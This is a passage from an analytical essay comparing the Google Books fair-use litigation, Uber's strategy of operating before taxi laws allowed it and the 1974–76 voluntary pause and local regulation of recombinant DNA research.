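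On 31 December 2015 the Authors Guild (2015) asked the Supreme Court to take the case. It argued that a use is transformative only if it produces new expression, meaning or message, and that verbatim copying for a new purpose does not. It also argued that the appeals courts disagreed on this point, which Google's *Brief in Opposition* (2016) denied. The Court declined to hear the case in April 2016. Such a refusal sets no precedent, so Leval's opinion binds only the federal courts in his region.

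### Microsoft and the Internet Archive

Microsoft opened a book search in late 2006, using out-of-copyright books from libraries and newer ones that publishers had agreed to include. It closed the service in May 2008, having scanned about 750,000 books. Google had scanned more than 12 million by March 2011. Microsoft attributed the closure to business strategy, and its search engine was far behind Google's in any case, so caution alone doesn't explain the decision. But the need for permission limited what Microsoft could offer. A search engine for books is most valuable for titles that people can't find otherwise, and many of those are out-of-print works whose owners are the hardest to trace.

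The Internet Archive took more risk than Google in one respect, because it lent out its scans of printed books in full, normally to one borrower at a time for each printed copy that it or a partner library held. It argued that a library may lend a book it owns, and that lending a scan under these conditions is equivalent. In March 2020, when the pandemic had closed libraries, it lifted the limit on the number of borrowers for about three months. Four large publishers sued that June.

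The Archive lost in 2023 and again in September 2024, on appeal to the same court that had decided for Google. Even its ordinary lending, one borrower per printed copy, was not fair use. The Archive had scanned whole books without asking, as Google had, but it was a non-profit and the appeals court accepted that its lending was non-commercial. It lost because borrowers received the complete book to read, which is what the publishers sell, and because publishers were already licensing e-books to libraries. The Archive argued that its lending did not harm sales, but it had the burden of proof and its evidence did not satisfy the court. Google had met the same burden because nobody could use its product to read a book. Judges have also rejected the fair use defence of Ross, an AI developer whose product competed with what it had copied.

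### What scanning did to book sales

Both sides in the Google case made claims about sales with little data. Authors feared that free access would replace purchases, and Google said it would help people find books to buy. Nagaraj and Reimers later measured the effect using Harvard's out-of-copyright books, which Google scanned between 2005 and 2009. A Harvard official told them that the scanning went shelf by shelf, with no selection by subject, so the date a book went online was nearly arbitrary. They could therefore compare the change in a book's sales after scanning with the change over the same years for books Google had not scanned, or had not scanned yet.

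Nagaraj and Reimers had sales figures from 2003 to 2011 for 9,204 English-language titles, of which Google had scanned 3,267. Scanning raised sales of printed copies by 4.8% on average. It raised the chance that a title sold at all in a given year by 7.7 percentage points, an increase of nearly half. The gain was slightly larger when they compared only pairs of scanned and unscanned books shelved next to each other. The published estimates supersede the rise of about 35% reported in an earlier draft, *Digitization and the Demand for Physical Works* (Nagaraj and Reimers, 2019).

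The effect on sales differed widely between books. Sales rose by more than 30% for books that had sold between 1 and 500 copies in the two years before scanning began. For books that had sold over 500, the estimate was a fall of about 12%, too imprecise to distinguish from no change. Loans from Harvard's own libraries fell by about 5%, perhaps because readers there could already find books through librarians and a good catalogue, and used the scans mostly to avoid a trip to the shelves. About half of the sales gain came from new printed editions, nearly all of them from independent publishers, who had fewer ways to find forgotten texts before Google put them online.

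The economists also roughly calculated that scanning a book cost Google about $16 and earned publishers about $3,750. The second figure deserves less trust because it applies the average percentage gain to average sales of about 5,000 copies over the period, an average raised by a small number of strong sellers. The median title in the sample sold no copies, and the strong sellers as a group did not clearly gain.

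A bigger limitation for judging the lawsuit is that Harvard had withheld its copyrighted books, so the study measures the effect of scanning only for books that anyone could read in full online and any publisher could reprint without a licence. Nagaraj and Reimers suggest that snippets might help sales even more, since they allow discovery without giving away the text, but they leave that question to future research. The suggestion is plausible, and Amazon reported a 9% rise in sales for books it had made searchable, but a company's figure for its own feature is weak evidence. The results weaken the prediction that free access must destroy sales, but the study did not measure how snippets affected living authors.

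### The objection that permission was the point

Many authors considered evidence about sales irrelevant. Nick Taylor, the Authors Guild's president in 2005, insisted that only authors had the right "to decide whether and how their works will be copied" (EDUCAUSE, *Authors Guild Sues Google Over Library Project*). On this view, an owner may refuse for any reason or none, and showing that the owner benefited does not excuse copying without permission. Tony Peake, a British author, wrote during the settlement dispute: "I do not want my books to be digitized." ASJA (2016), a society of American journalists and authors, also objected on financial grounds, telling the Supreme Court that the snippet programme was affecting writers' livelihoods and that the ruling tilted the law towards people who use copyrighted work without paying for it.

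Leval answered that copyright has never given authors complete control. Its main purpose is to expand public knowledge, and it rewards authors to serve that purpose. A critic can quote a novel in a hostile review without the novelist's consent. The law does not require permission for a fair use, so Google's failure to ask does not settle whether it had to. Leval added that authors have no exclusive right to supply information about their books.

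That reply works against the claim that owners may forbid any use. It works less well against the narrower complaint that Google made and kept complete copies and, as the Guild put it, paid the libraries with more copies, which reviewers don't do. The publishers' lawyer told Chin in 2010 that his clients had sued over the act of scanning, "cover to cover", and had not been so concerned about the uses. The disagreement is about whether the wrong lies in making the copy, which would make Google's careful limits on snippets irrelevant, or in what the public receives, which would make them nearly decisive.

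Google's defenders also argued that asking millions of owners for permission, many of them dead, was not feasible, and that a book search without the books of untraceable owners would lose much of its value. This is convincing for orphan books, but it does not explain why Google scanned books whose publishers were in business and easy to reach. Google already ran a programme in which publishers could submit their books, so it could have asked the owners it could find and scanned without permission only the books whose owners it could not. That would have been slower, and a publisher's refusal would have left gaps in the index, but it would have met much of the objection.

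Since the ruling, authors who object to Google's scanning have depended largely on Google's goodwill. Google lets copyright owners remove a book from snippet view with an online form. Leval mentioned the form when he described the service, but he did not list it among the limits that kept snippets from replacing the book. Google could therefore probably withdraw the form without losing its defence, though it could not be as confident of that defence if it showed longer extracts.

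## Uber and ride-sharing

Uber runs a phone app that matches riders with nearby drivers, sets the fare and keeps a percentage of it. From 2012, many of its drivers used their own cars and had no taxi licences. Uber's legal position was weaker than that of Google, which could argue that copyright law already allowed its book scanning and eventually won in court. In many cities a regulator or a judge told Uber that taxi law covered its service, and Uber kept operating while it tried to get the law changed.

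### What the taxi rules required

Many American cities began to limit taxi numbers during the Great Depression. Robert Hughes's *Regulatory Entrepreneurship, Fair Competition, and Obeying the Law* explains that competition among drivers desperate for income had pushed fares so low that drivers demanded tips and neglected their vehicles to avoid losing money. By 1934, according to Michael Kang's *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking*, half of the cities with more than 100,000 people restricted entry to the trade.

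Big cities typically set taxi fares and required each cab to carry a medallion, a permit issued in fixed numbers. Drivers had to pass background checks, in some places with fingerprints, and their cars had to meet safety and insurance standards. Ride-sharing conflicted with most of these rules. Anyone with a suitable car could sign up, so the number of vehicles was unlimited, and fares rose and fell with demand. Medallions had meanwhile become investments. Most owners now lease them to drivers, so the limit no longer protects drivers' incomes as the cities had intended.

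Uber began cautiously, as an app through which registered limousine drivers took orders in their idle hours. Two rivals, Lyft and Sidecar, were the first to use private drivers. Uber lobbied local governments to prosecute them, and its chief executive, Travis Kalanick, called every Lyft trip a "criminal misdemeanor". In 2012 Uber copied the idea with UberX, and Kalanick changed his mind about its legality. The companies argued that they were merely brokers between private individuals, and that nobody had written the taxi rules with such a service in mind.

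That argument had some merit at first. Hughes accepts that Uber could make it in good faith when it entered Philadelphia in 2014. But it grew weaker each time an official rejected it. In San Francisco, its first city, Uber ignored an order to stop operating. In 2014 the New York attorney general's office told a court that three agencies had warned Lyft to stop, and that it had "simply waltzed into New York and set up shop". Kalanick's earlier remark about Lyft also makes it hard to believe that Uber had much doubt about the law. It was still uncertain whether officials would enforce the rules and how long the rules would last.

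### Regulatory entrepreneurship

Pollman and Barry's *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (2017) gave this strategy its name. A regulatory entrepreneur is a company that enters a business knowing it must get the law changed to succeed, and plans from the start to do so. Most companies lobby, but usually to protect a business that is already legal. American carmakers, for example, have long fought stricter fuel standards, but making cars was legal when they started. The change in the law does not have to be formal. If a regulator credibly promises not to enforce a rule, Pollman and Barry point out, the company is as well off as if the legislature had amended it.

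Uber used three tactics. It started without permission, relying on the most favourable reading of the rules. It then tried to become "too big to ban" before regulators could react. Between 2013 and 2014 it grew from 60 cities in 21 countries to 250 cities in 50, and in some places it cut fares so far that it was paying part of the cost of each ride. The low fares brought in customers who could also vote, and who would complain if a politician took the service away.

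The third tactic was to get those customers to put pressure on officials. When Virginia's motor vehicle department ordered Uber to stop, the company sent its users in the state the responsible official's contact details. Hundreds wrote to him, and he worked through the weekend to reply. Uber also hired lobbyists, and within 48 hours the state's transportation secretary had told the department to leave Uber's drivers alone. In New York in 2015, Mayor Bill de Blasio proposed a cap on the company's growth. Uber added a "de Blasio" button to its app, which consistently showed a 25-minute wait for a car and then led users to a petition. City Hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days and dropped the plan, at least for a time.

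Whether these tactics work depends on the business, the law and the company. The business must be able to add users quickly and cheaply, contact them often, and appeal to both rich and poor. Uber's New York customers included high earners going home in the rain, and its advertisements there showed drivers who had struggled to pay their mortgages before joining.

A company can test a law only if it can bear the penalties. In some states, running an unlicensed money transfer business is a felony punishable by prison, and Pollman and Barry note that mobile payment companies have been less willing to test the rules. City and state laws are easier to challenge than national ones, because a company can choose where to fight first and survive a few defeats. It also helps if politicians rather than federal judges make the decision, because politicians need votes. Companies that take this approach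 are usually well-funded start-ups whose investors will accept years of losses in return for growth.

These conditions explain why popularity helps a company so little in a copyright dispute. The music-sharing service Napster gained publicity and users from the lawsuit against it, but it lost in federal court and went bankrupt. Aereo, which streamed broadcast television over the internet, lost in the Supreme Court and also went bankrupt. Kang adds that the strategy works only when the government enforces the rule, because a private competitor with its own right to sue doesn't have to care what voters think. Taxi companies sued to force governments to act against Uber and Lyft, but courts dismissed most of the claims.

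### Where the strategy worked and where it failed

Miami-Dade County's rules for hired cars were among the strictest in the United States. Passengers had to book any hired car other than a taxi at least an hour ahead and pay a minimum fare more than three times the hourly taxi rate. Uber launched anyway, with more than 10,000 drivers, and paid their fines and impound fees. Uber and Lyft together paid about $4 million in fines, less than $400 for each of Uber's drivers.

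In January 2016 the chair of the county commission, Jean Monestime, a former taxi driver, proposed a law that Uber said would force it to leave. The company emailed its customers under the heading "WE NEED YOUR VOICE", and Monestime's office was soon getting five to ten calls an hour. Monestime withdrew the proposal within days, and a bill that Uber supported passed its first vote by ten to two. By May the service was legal. The county had also scrapped many of its taxi rules, which gave some relief to the companies that had obeyed them.

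UberX operated illegally in Philadelphia from 2014 to 2016. In 2015 a judge ruled that the city's taxi regulations applied to it, and UberX and Lyft kept operating in breach of an injunction. The Pennsylvania legislature legalised them in 2016. Unlike in Miami-Dade, where politicians had tolerated a service they could have shut down, the companies in Philadelphia were disobeying a court.

**Austin.** Three-quarters of Austin's residents commuted by car, and relatively few relied on ride-sharing. When the city council wanted drivers to give fingerprints, Uber and Lyft campaigned against it. The question went to a referendum in May 2016, which the companies lost by 56% to 44%, and they left the city. Most residents said in surveys that they had little trouble without them, because smaller ride-sharing companies willing to obey the rules had taken their place. Uber and Lyft later persuaded the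 Texas legislature to override Austin's rules.

In the Netherlands, Uber offered UberPop, a service whose drivers had no taxi licences. The ministry responsible for taxi law said it did not regard Uber as a legitimate partner for discussing new rules while UberPop was breaking the existing ones. The ministry decided against legalising the service, and Uber eventually shut it down. Breaking the rules had kept Uber out of the negotiations, although officials might have turned the company down anyway.

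The broker argument failed across the European Union in December 2017. A Barcelona taxi drivers' association had sued Uber, and a Spanish court asked the EU's Court of Justice what kind of service the company provided. The Court of Justice held that it was a transport service, because Uber had decisive influence over the terms on which drivers worked, and they would not have found their passengers without the app. EU law restricts national licensing of online services but leaves most rules on city transport to each country, so the ruling left member states free to demand licences.

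Uber also built a tool, known as Greyball, that identified government officials and stopped them from finding its cars in the app.

### What riders gained

Economists measure the benefit of a service to its customers as consumer surplus, the difference between what people pay and the most they would have been willing to pay. It is usually hard to estimate because nobody observes that maximum. In *Using Big Data to Estimate Consumer Surplus*, Cohen, Hahn and colleagues (2016) estimated it from almost 50 million observations in Uber's own records.

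When demand is high, Uber raises its prices by a rounded multiplier. Marginal Revolution's *What is the social value of Uber?* (2016) explains that customers saw 1.2 when the calculated multiplier was 1.249, and 1.3 when it was 1.251. Market conditions in the two cases were almost identical, so if fewer people booked at 1.3, the higher price was the likely reason. By repeating this comparison at each rounding point, economists could work out how many riders would drop out at each price, and from that how much the remaining riders would have been willing to pay.

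"Using Big Data to Estimate Consumer Surplus: The Case of Uber" estimated that UberX generated $2.9 billion in consumer surplus in four American cities in 2015, or about $1.60 for every dollar spent on the service. A rougher calculation for the whole country gave $6.8 billion. Two of the five economists who wrote the paper worked for Uber, UChicago News reported, but its design is still a good way to measure how riders respond to price.

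It is less suited to measuring what the world gained from Uber's existence. Somebody who has already opened the app on a wet night has few alternatives, but if Uber had never launched, the same person might have booked a taxi, caught a bus or stayed closer to home. *Demand and Consumer Surplus in the On-demand Economy* later modelled New York riders who could switch to taxis and public transport, and estimated a gain of 72 cents per dollar spent on Uber and Lyft. The gains were largest where and when taxis and public transport served people badly. Neither figure subtracts the losses of taxi owners or the harm from extra traffic, and one study that Hughes cites found that ride-sharing was the biggest contributor to growing congestion in San Francisco between 2010 and 2016.

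Austin also makes it harder to use these figures to defend lawbreaking. Its residents kept most of the convenience of ride-sharing with companies that fingerprinted drivers. The gains that Cohen and colleagues measured came from the app, the flexible prices and the extra cars. Uber probably had to break rules that limited taxi numbers and fixed fares to provide those, but it did not have to break every safety rule.

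### Road deaths

Ride-sharing could reduce road deaths by giving drunk people another way home, or increase them by putting more cars on the road. Barrios, Hochberg and Yi compared American cities before and after Uber or Lyft arrived and found that deaths rose by about 3%. Other researchers have found a fall or no change.

Anderson and Davis (2021), in *Uber and Alcohol-Related Traffic Fatalities*, argue that the date Uber arrived in a city is a poor measure of how much people there use ride-sharing. It explains less than 3% of the differences in ride-sharing between neighbourhoods, because a company can operate in a city for years while hardly anyone in some districts uses it. When they used arrival dates, their results were inconsistent and statistically insignificant. Using Uber's monthly ride counts for each neighbourhood, they estimated that ride-sharing had cut alcohol-related traffic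 deaths by 6.1% and all traffic deaths by 4.0%.

A later version of Anderson and Davis's paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Uber and Traffic Fatalities* (2023), puts the fall in traffic deaths at 5.4% in areas where ride-sharing operates. The effect is concentrated at night and at weekends, when drunk driving is most common, and that pattern is the best reason to believe the estimate. The main doubt is that ridership may grow fastest in neighbourhoods where other changes are also making the roads safer. On balance, Anderson and Davis have the stronger evidence because they measured how much people used the service.

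### What taxi owners and drivers lost

Taxi owners' losses are easier to see. Kang reports that the price of a New York medallion fell from more than $1 million in 2013 to less than $200,000 by 2016. In Chicago, prices fell from $350,000 to less than $100,000 over roughly the same period. Part of a medallion's price reflected the profits of a protected market, so some of the owners' losses were money that passengers had been overpaying. But someone who bought a medallion in 2013 still lost most of its value, having paid a price that depended on the city keeping its own rules.

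Taxi medallion owners had followed the law, and Uber, which ignored it, took their customers. The Google Books dispute had no clear counterpart to these owners, because Google's snippets probably cost most authors little.

In March 2024, about ten years after UberX arrived in Australia, Uber agreed to pay A$271.8 million to settle a class action there on behalf of more than 8,000 taxi and hire-car owners and drivers, who said it had launched the service illegally and taken their income. The settlement averaged less than A$34,000 each before legal fees, and it meant that no court decided whether Uber owed them anything. A company planning the same strategy elsewhere could treat a payment of that size, so long after the launch, as an ordinary cost of business.

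Uber's argument that it was only a broker also affected its own drivers, since a broker does not owe them a minimum wage or holiday pay. Their status still depends on where they work:

- In the United Kingdom, the Supreme Court ruled in February 2021 that Uber's drivers were "workers", a category with a right to the minimum wage and paid holidays but without all the protections of an employee.
- In California, voters passed Proposition 22 in November 2020. It treats app-based drivers as independent contractors with some guaranteed benefits. Uber, Lyft and other app companies had spent about $200 million on the campaign, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the measure in July 2024.
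- In the European Union, a 2024 directive requires member states to presume that a person is an employee if the platform directs and controls the work. Governments had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law.

### Hughes: why breaking the rules is unfair

Hughes argues that regulatory entrepreneurship is presumptively wrong in a democracy, even when the rules are bad. The argument starts with every company's expectation that other people won't steal its equipment or empty its bank account. Most of what a company owns, such as money and shares, exists only because the law created it, so a company that demands respect for its property is demanding respect for the law.

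The law also sets the terms on which businesses compete. A hotel owner or taxi company is entitled to use its property in a market where its competitors obey the same rules. Hughes concludes that a company that gains an advantage by breaking those rules takes something from its competitors, much as a thief does. Such a company cannot fairly insist on its own legal rights while ignoring theirs.

A regulatory entrepreneur could answer that it breaks only bad rules, only to get them changed, and would accept others doing the same. Hughes replies with the example of Jane, who thinks walkers should be free to cross private land. She starts trespassing and encourages others to join her. Nobody can police every field, so if even a small minority copies her, the trespass law stops working, whatever the majority thinks. Landowners might have good arguments for keeping the law, but Jane has made them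 irrelevant. She bypasses the voters and legislators whom civil disobedience normally tries to persuade.

According to Hughes, a business has a conclusive duty to obey a regulation when three conditions hold:

1. The business relies on other people's respect for property rights that are large or legally complex.
2. Well-informed people reasonably believe that the regulation is just.
3. The political process gives all citizens a meaningful chance to influence the law through argument.

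Hughes admits that existing democracies do not meet the third condition, since politicians often listen only to people with money or connections. But he thinks a company with money and connections cannot use that as an excuse, because it could get a hearing itself. The second condition protects people who broke segregation laws, because those laws had no reasonable defence. It would also excuse a company that broke a 2014 French law that forbade app-based car services to show customers where their cars were before they booked. Hughes can find no purpose in that rule except to protect taxis.

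Philadelphia is Hughes's hardest case. The business ethicist Young had defended Uber there, arguing that the rules were bad and that the Philadelphia Parking Authority, which was responsible for them, did not answer to the public. A local newspaper had called the authority a "patronage haven", and a Republican governor had appointed most of its board although the city votes heavily for Democrats. Hughes agrees that these facts are troubling, but he thinks reasonable people could support taxi rules to protect passengers, limit traffic or keep up drivers' pay. He also thinks Uber could have gone to the state legislature, which did change the law in 2016. By 2014 the company had hired David Plouffe, who had managed Barack Obama's 2008 presidential campaign. Hughes concludes that Uber may have been entitled to start in Philadelphia while the law was unclear, but should have stopped once the court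 ruled.

The second condition is easy to meet, because almost any business rule has some sincere and well-informed defender, so in practice Hughes would forbid nearly all deliberate lawbreaking by large companies. He would probably accept that result, but his case then depends heavily on lawful campaigning being a realistic way to change the rules.

### Kang: some rules change only when someone breaks them

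Kang doubts that it is. A rule that limits competition gives a few companies a large benefit and costs each member of the public very little, so the companies defend it fiercely and the public ignores it. Limits on taxis had lasted about eighty years this way. If Uber had asked first, officials would probably have refused, and the public would never have tried the service. By launching without permission, Uber forced politicians to decide in the open, when voters had already used both taxis and Uber. Kang compares the result to a referendum.

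Hughes's evidence from Philadelphia does not fully answer this. The legislature listened to Uber in 2016, after two years of illegal service had won it many customers in the state, but it might not have listened in 2014. Carmakers, which had far more political weight than Uber, tried for decades to weaken state laws that made them sell through independent dealers, and failed. Lawful campaigning sometimes works. Federal Express began lobbying hard in 1976 against the federal rules on air cargo, and Congress lifted them a year later. But Pollman and Barry think Federal Express was unusually lucky, because its largest competitor changed sides and the head of the regulator supported lifting the rules.

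Kang acknowledges that Uber was a rich company seeking profit, and he does not compare its motives with those of civil rights protesters. He also shows that the public can reject a company that launches before the law is settled. Electric scooter firms copied Uber's tactics, but their scooters blocked pavements, and cities restricted them without much protest. New York enforced strict limits on Airbnb, the home-rental company, after residents blamed short-term lets for rising rents and noisy neighbours.

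The contest over ride-sharing was lopsided as a referendum, though. Riders were often judging fares that investors subsidised, and Uber chose what its app told them about a politician's plan. Uber could instantly reach its customers and drivers, but taxi owners and residents stuck in the extra traffic had no such channel. Austin is the most awkward case for Kang, because the city held an actual referendum, the companies lost it, and they then got the state to override the result. Kang mentions the override only in a footnote.

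When a firm skirts the law, it also puts pressure on its rivals to do the same, as Harvard Business Review's *Digital Business Models Should Have to Follow the Law, Too* (2015) warns. Uber, for example, moved into unlicensed rides only after Lyft and Sidecar had done so and its attempts to have them prosecuted had failed to stop them.

Kang's argument is most convincing for the caps on taxi numbers, which benefited medallion owners and which few passengers would have defended. It is much weaker for fingerprint checks and insurance, which protect passengers who cannot easily judge a driver themselves. It is weakest once a court has ruled, because the company is then defying the courts it would rely on to protect its own property.

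A government can let the public try a new service legally by granting a temporary permit and deciding later. Virginia gave Uber and Lyft such permits, but only after they had launched without permission and Uber's customers had sent an official many emails.

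## The pause on gene-splicing experiments, 1974 to 1976

In July 1974 eleven American biologists asked scientists around the world to postpone two kinds of genetic experiment. No law required this, and no regulator had asked for it. The biologists wanted time to find out whether the experiments could spread disease. Their request led to an international conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and to US government guidelines in June 1976, under which most of the work went ahead.

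### How gene splicing works and what scientists feared

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different sources, often from species that cannot breed with each other. The steps below follow *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976), a public explanation from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research.

1. Scientists extract DNA from two kinds of cell and cut both with an enzyme that leaves ends able to rejoin.
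2. One of the two DNAs serves as the carrier, or vector. It is usually a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that a bacterium copies separately from its chromosome, or the DNA of a virus. When scientists mix the cut pieces, some of the foreign DNA joins the vector.
3. They insert the combined molecule into a host cell. Each time the host divides, its descendants inherit the foreign genes.

By 1974 the usual host was the bacterium *E. coli*, which scientists knew better than almost any other organism and had already given genes from toads and fruit flies. But strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut and swap genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. A laboratory worker might swallow a few altered bacteria and pass on a gene for a toxin or antibiotic resistance, or one from a cancer-causing virus. Unlike a chemical spill, which becomes more dilute as it spreads, the bacteria would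 multiply. The biologist Sydney Brenner warned that in this field "accidents are self-replicating and could also be contagious" (quoted in Cobb, 2025, *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*).

The alarm began when Janet Mertz, a student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in laboratory animals into *E. coli*. Other scientists objected, and Berg's group held off. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) traces a first, smaller Asilomar conference in 1973 to Mertz's plan. Another of Berg's students, John Morrow, then worked with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer to copy toad DNA in *E. coli*, and several other groups were soon planning similar work.

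### The letter of July 1974

Scientists at a conference on nucleic acids in 1973 voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger. The Academy set up a committee under Berg, whose members included Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure. In a letter to the journal *Science*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked others to join them in deferring two types of experiment:

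- **Type 1:** making plasmids that could give bacteria antibiotic resistance or the ability to produce toxins, if those bacteria did not already have it.
- **Type 2:** joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

The committee asked scientists only to weigh carefully any plan to put ordinary animal DNA into bacteria, and it requested no restrictions on the rest of the field. The deferral would last until someone had evaluated the hazards or found ways to contain them. The committee also asked NIH to set up an advisory body and called for an international meeting early the next year.

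The committee admitted that its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that scientists would have to postpone or even abandon some worthwhile experiments. This reasoning is close to what people now call the precautionary principle. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the pause was "universally observed".

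### Asilomar, February 1975

About 150 people came to Asilomar, including 52 scientists from abroad, 16 journalists and four lawyers. By then the question was under what conditions the research should go ahead. Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted everyone to get on with their work, and interrupted to say that nobody could even measure the risks.

The lawyers may have changed some minds. According to Michigan Public (2025), they warned that if the scientists were not careful, less informed and less sympathetic people would step in. Cobb thinks most participants chose reform over the status quo because they feared harsher federal rules. That would make the conference less selfless than its reputation, though participants could also have been worried about an epidemic.

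The organisers, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), concluded in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that most of the work should proceed, with containment matched as closely as possible to the estimated risk. Precautions would be strictest at the beginning and change as evidence came in. Some experiments would still have to wait, such as those with genes for toxins, with DNA from highly dangerous microbes, or with more than ten litres of a culture that could make harmful products.

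The most useful new idea was to weaken the bacteria so that any that escaped would die. This also made the end of the pause less abrupt. Scientists could now join virus DNA to plasmids in principle, but much of that work required weakened bacteria that nobody had finished making.

### How the 1976 guidelines matched risk to containment

NIH turned the conference's outline into detailed guidelines, which its director, Donald Fredrickson, issued on 23 June 1976. NIH (1976) said they were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) explains the two scales the guidelines used.

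Physical containment levels, P1 to P4, applied to the laboratory, while biological containment levels, EK1 to EK3, applied to the bacteria. EK1 meant using K12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that does not normally settle in the human gut, with standard vectors. EK2 required weakening the bacteria or the vector until a foreign gene had no more than about one chance in 100 million of surviving outside special laboratory conditions. EK3 meant an EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals or people.

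Every experiment needed a level on both scales, so that if one barrier failed, the other could make up for it. The examples below are "shotgun" experiments, in which scientists cut up all of an organism's DNA and insert the mixed fragments into *E. coli*.

| Physical level | What the laboratory needed | Example source of DNA | Biological level |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Ordinary good practice for handling microbes | Harmless bacteria that already swap genes with *E. coli* | EK1 |
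| P2 | Special procedures and some safety equipment | Harmless plants | EK1 |
| P3 | Stricter controls, including low air pressure to keep microbes in | Birds | EK2 |
| P4 | An isolated facility built for dangerous microbes, with airlocks and showers | Monkeys and other primates | EK2 |

Experiments with DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes with *E. coli* required the least containment because they were unlikely to produce a combination that had not already occurred in nature. Experiments with primate DNA required the most because primate tissue may hide viruses that infect people, and primate genes might work in a human body. A scientist could do the primate experiment in a P3 laboratory with EK3 bacteria, but by January 1977 nobody had submitted an EK3 system for approval.

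Scientists could also drop one step on either containment scale, to P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1, if they purified a fragment of bird DNA to 99% and showed that it contained no harmful genes. The reasoning was that a mixture of unknown genes is more dangerous than one known gene.

The guidelines banned six classes of experiment, including cloning genes for very powerful toxins, such as botulinum, and releasing any altered organism into the environment.

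The guidelines were not law. At first they covered only research that NIH did or paid for, as the Congressional Research Service (1982) noted. Other federal agencies later applied them to the scientists they funded, but a private company using its own money could legally ignore them.

### Cambridge steps in

Harvard was meanwhile planning a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some of its own biologists objected, as did Science for the People, a left-wing scientists' group, which warned that the laboratory's exhaust would blow towards a daycare centre. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how Mayor Alfred Vellucci learned of the plan from a local newspaper. Vellucci, who had fought Harvard for years, asked why anyone would do such work in one of the most densely populated cities in the country when they could use a maximum-security laboratory somewhere remote.

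The city council opened hearings on 23 June 1976, the day NIH released its guidelines. According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, the council voted five to four on 7 July for a three-month "good faith" halt to P3 and P4 experiments and for a board to examine the matter.

The city manager, James Sullivan, had to choose its members. In a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976), he rejected a board of supporters, opponents and neutral members because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He also rejected a board of experts because the scientists were divided and few would come without an opinion. He chose local residents, including a former mayor, a nun who worked at a Catholic hospital, a structural engineer, a public health nurse and a doctor who specialised in infections.

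They heard 75 hours of testimony and deliberated for 25, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*, and unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead under rules slightly stricter than NIH's. When they reported in January 1977, Vellucci wanted to extend the halt by 90 days but got only 30, according to Dalton's *DNA, Eventually*. On 7 February the council, including Vellucci, voted nine to none to pass the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977).

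The ordinance turned NIH's conditions on grants into binding law for everyone in the city, including private companies. All P3 work now had to use bacteria of at least EK2 standard, and institutions had to try to check whether altered bacteria were surviving in their workers' intestines. The ordinance banned anything riskier than P3 with EK2, including the primate experiment in the table. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day and possible closure.

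Some scientists resented the delay. David Baltimore, an MIT biologist who had signed the 1974 letter, complained to the university that the ordinance forbade work NIH allowed: "We need to be cloning now." Harvard's biologists had to borrow space elsewhere until their P3 laboratory was ready. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist and a founder of the company Biogen, did important gene-cloning experiments at a British biological warfare research centre because he feared the local rules would slow him down.

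Yet Biogen chose Cambridge for its American laboratory in 1980. One of its executives explained that the battle had "been fought" there, while the surrounding towns were uncertain. Another firm, the Genetics Institute, first tried Somerville, which had no rules and considered banning the work, and then Boston, which wrote an ordinance after residents protested. It settled in Cambridge in 1982. Biogen accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees. It refused only an annual review of its permit, because the city could then withdraw permission every year, which would put millions of dollars of investment at risk.

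Both companies wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and Californian firms grew quickly while avoiding local regulation, so strict rules were not the main attraction. But the Cambridge experience counts against the assumption that companies always prefer fewer rules. According to Cambridge Day (2026), 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits for biological research in the city. The 1976 hearings have become a play, and LeMoult (2026) reports in *Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* that people see them as a model of public participation in science.

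### Why the rules became looser

NIH had promised to review its guidelines at least once a year, and within a few years the evidence suggested they were too strict.

In June 1977 specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review what was known about K12. They concluded that adding pieces of foreign DNA could not accidentally turn it into a bacterium that causes epidemics. Disease-causing bacteria need many traits that work together, such as the ability to cling to the gut, and K12 has lost too many of them. The conclusion was about epidemics and did not rule out illness in a single worker.

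NIH also ran the most feared experiment. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin put the complete DNA of polyoma, a virus that readily infects mice, into weakened *E. coli* under P4 conditions. Mice that swallowed the bacteria did not catch the virus. In the same period, biologists discovered that stretches of unrelated DNA interrupt most animal genes. Bacteria cannot remove these stretches, so a random piece of animal DNA is unlikely to make a working protein in *E. coli*.

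NIH lowered the required containment levels at the end of 1978 and again in 1980. By the early 1980s most experiments with K12 needed only ordinary laboratory hygiene. The evidence probably mattered more than the politics, because the first large reductions came before Reagan took office in January 1981. Scheffler notes that the relaxation also suited the Reagan administration's pro-business mood.

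### Was the pause worth it?

Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, call the outcome "a remarkable success story". Private companies followed the guidelines voluntarily, NIH loosened them as experience grew, and the field later produced human insulin, vaccines and pest-resistant crops. Asilomar took place only seven months after the letter, and the deferred experiments were a small part of the research. The delay did little harm compared with fifty years of benefits, although Baltimore may not have seen it that way in 1977.

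Imperiale and Casadevall also say that the fears were "greatly overstated". Cambridge Day reports that no known public health crisis anywhere has been linked to the research. That alone is weak evidence about the original danger, because the precautions may have prevented a crisis. The stronger evidence is that scientists have done most of this work for more than forty years with hardly any special precautions and without a crisis.

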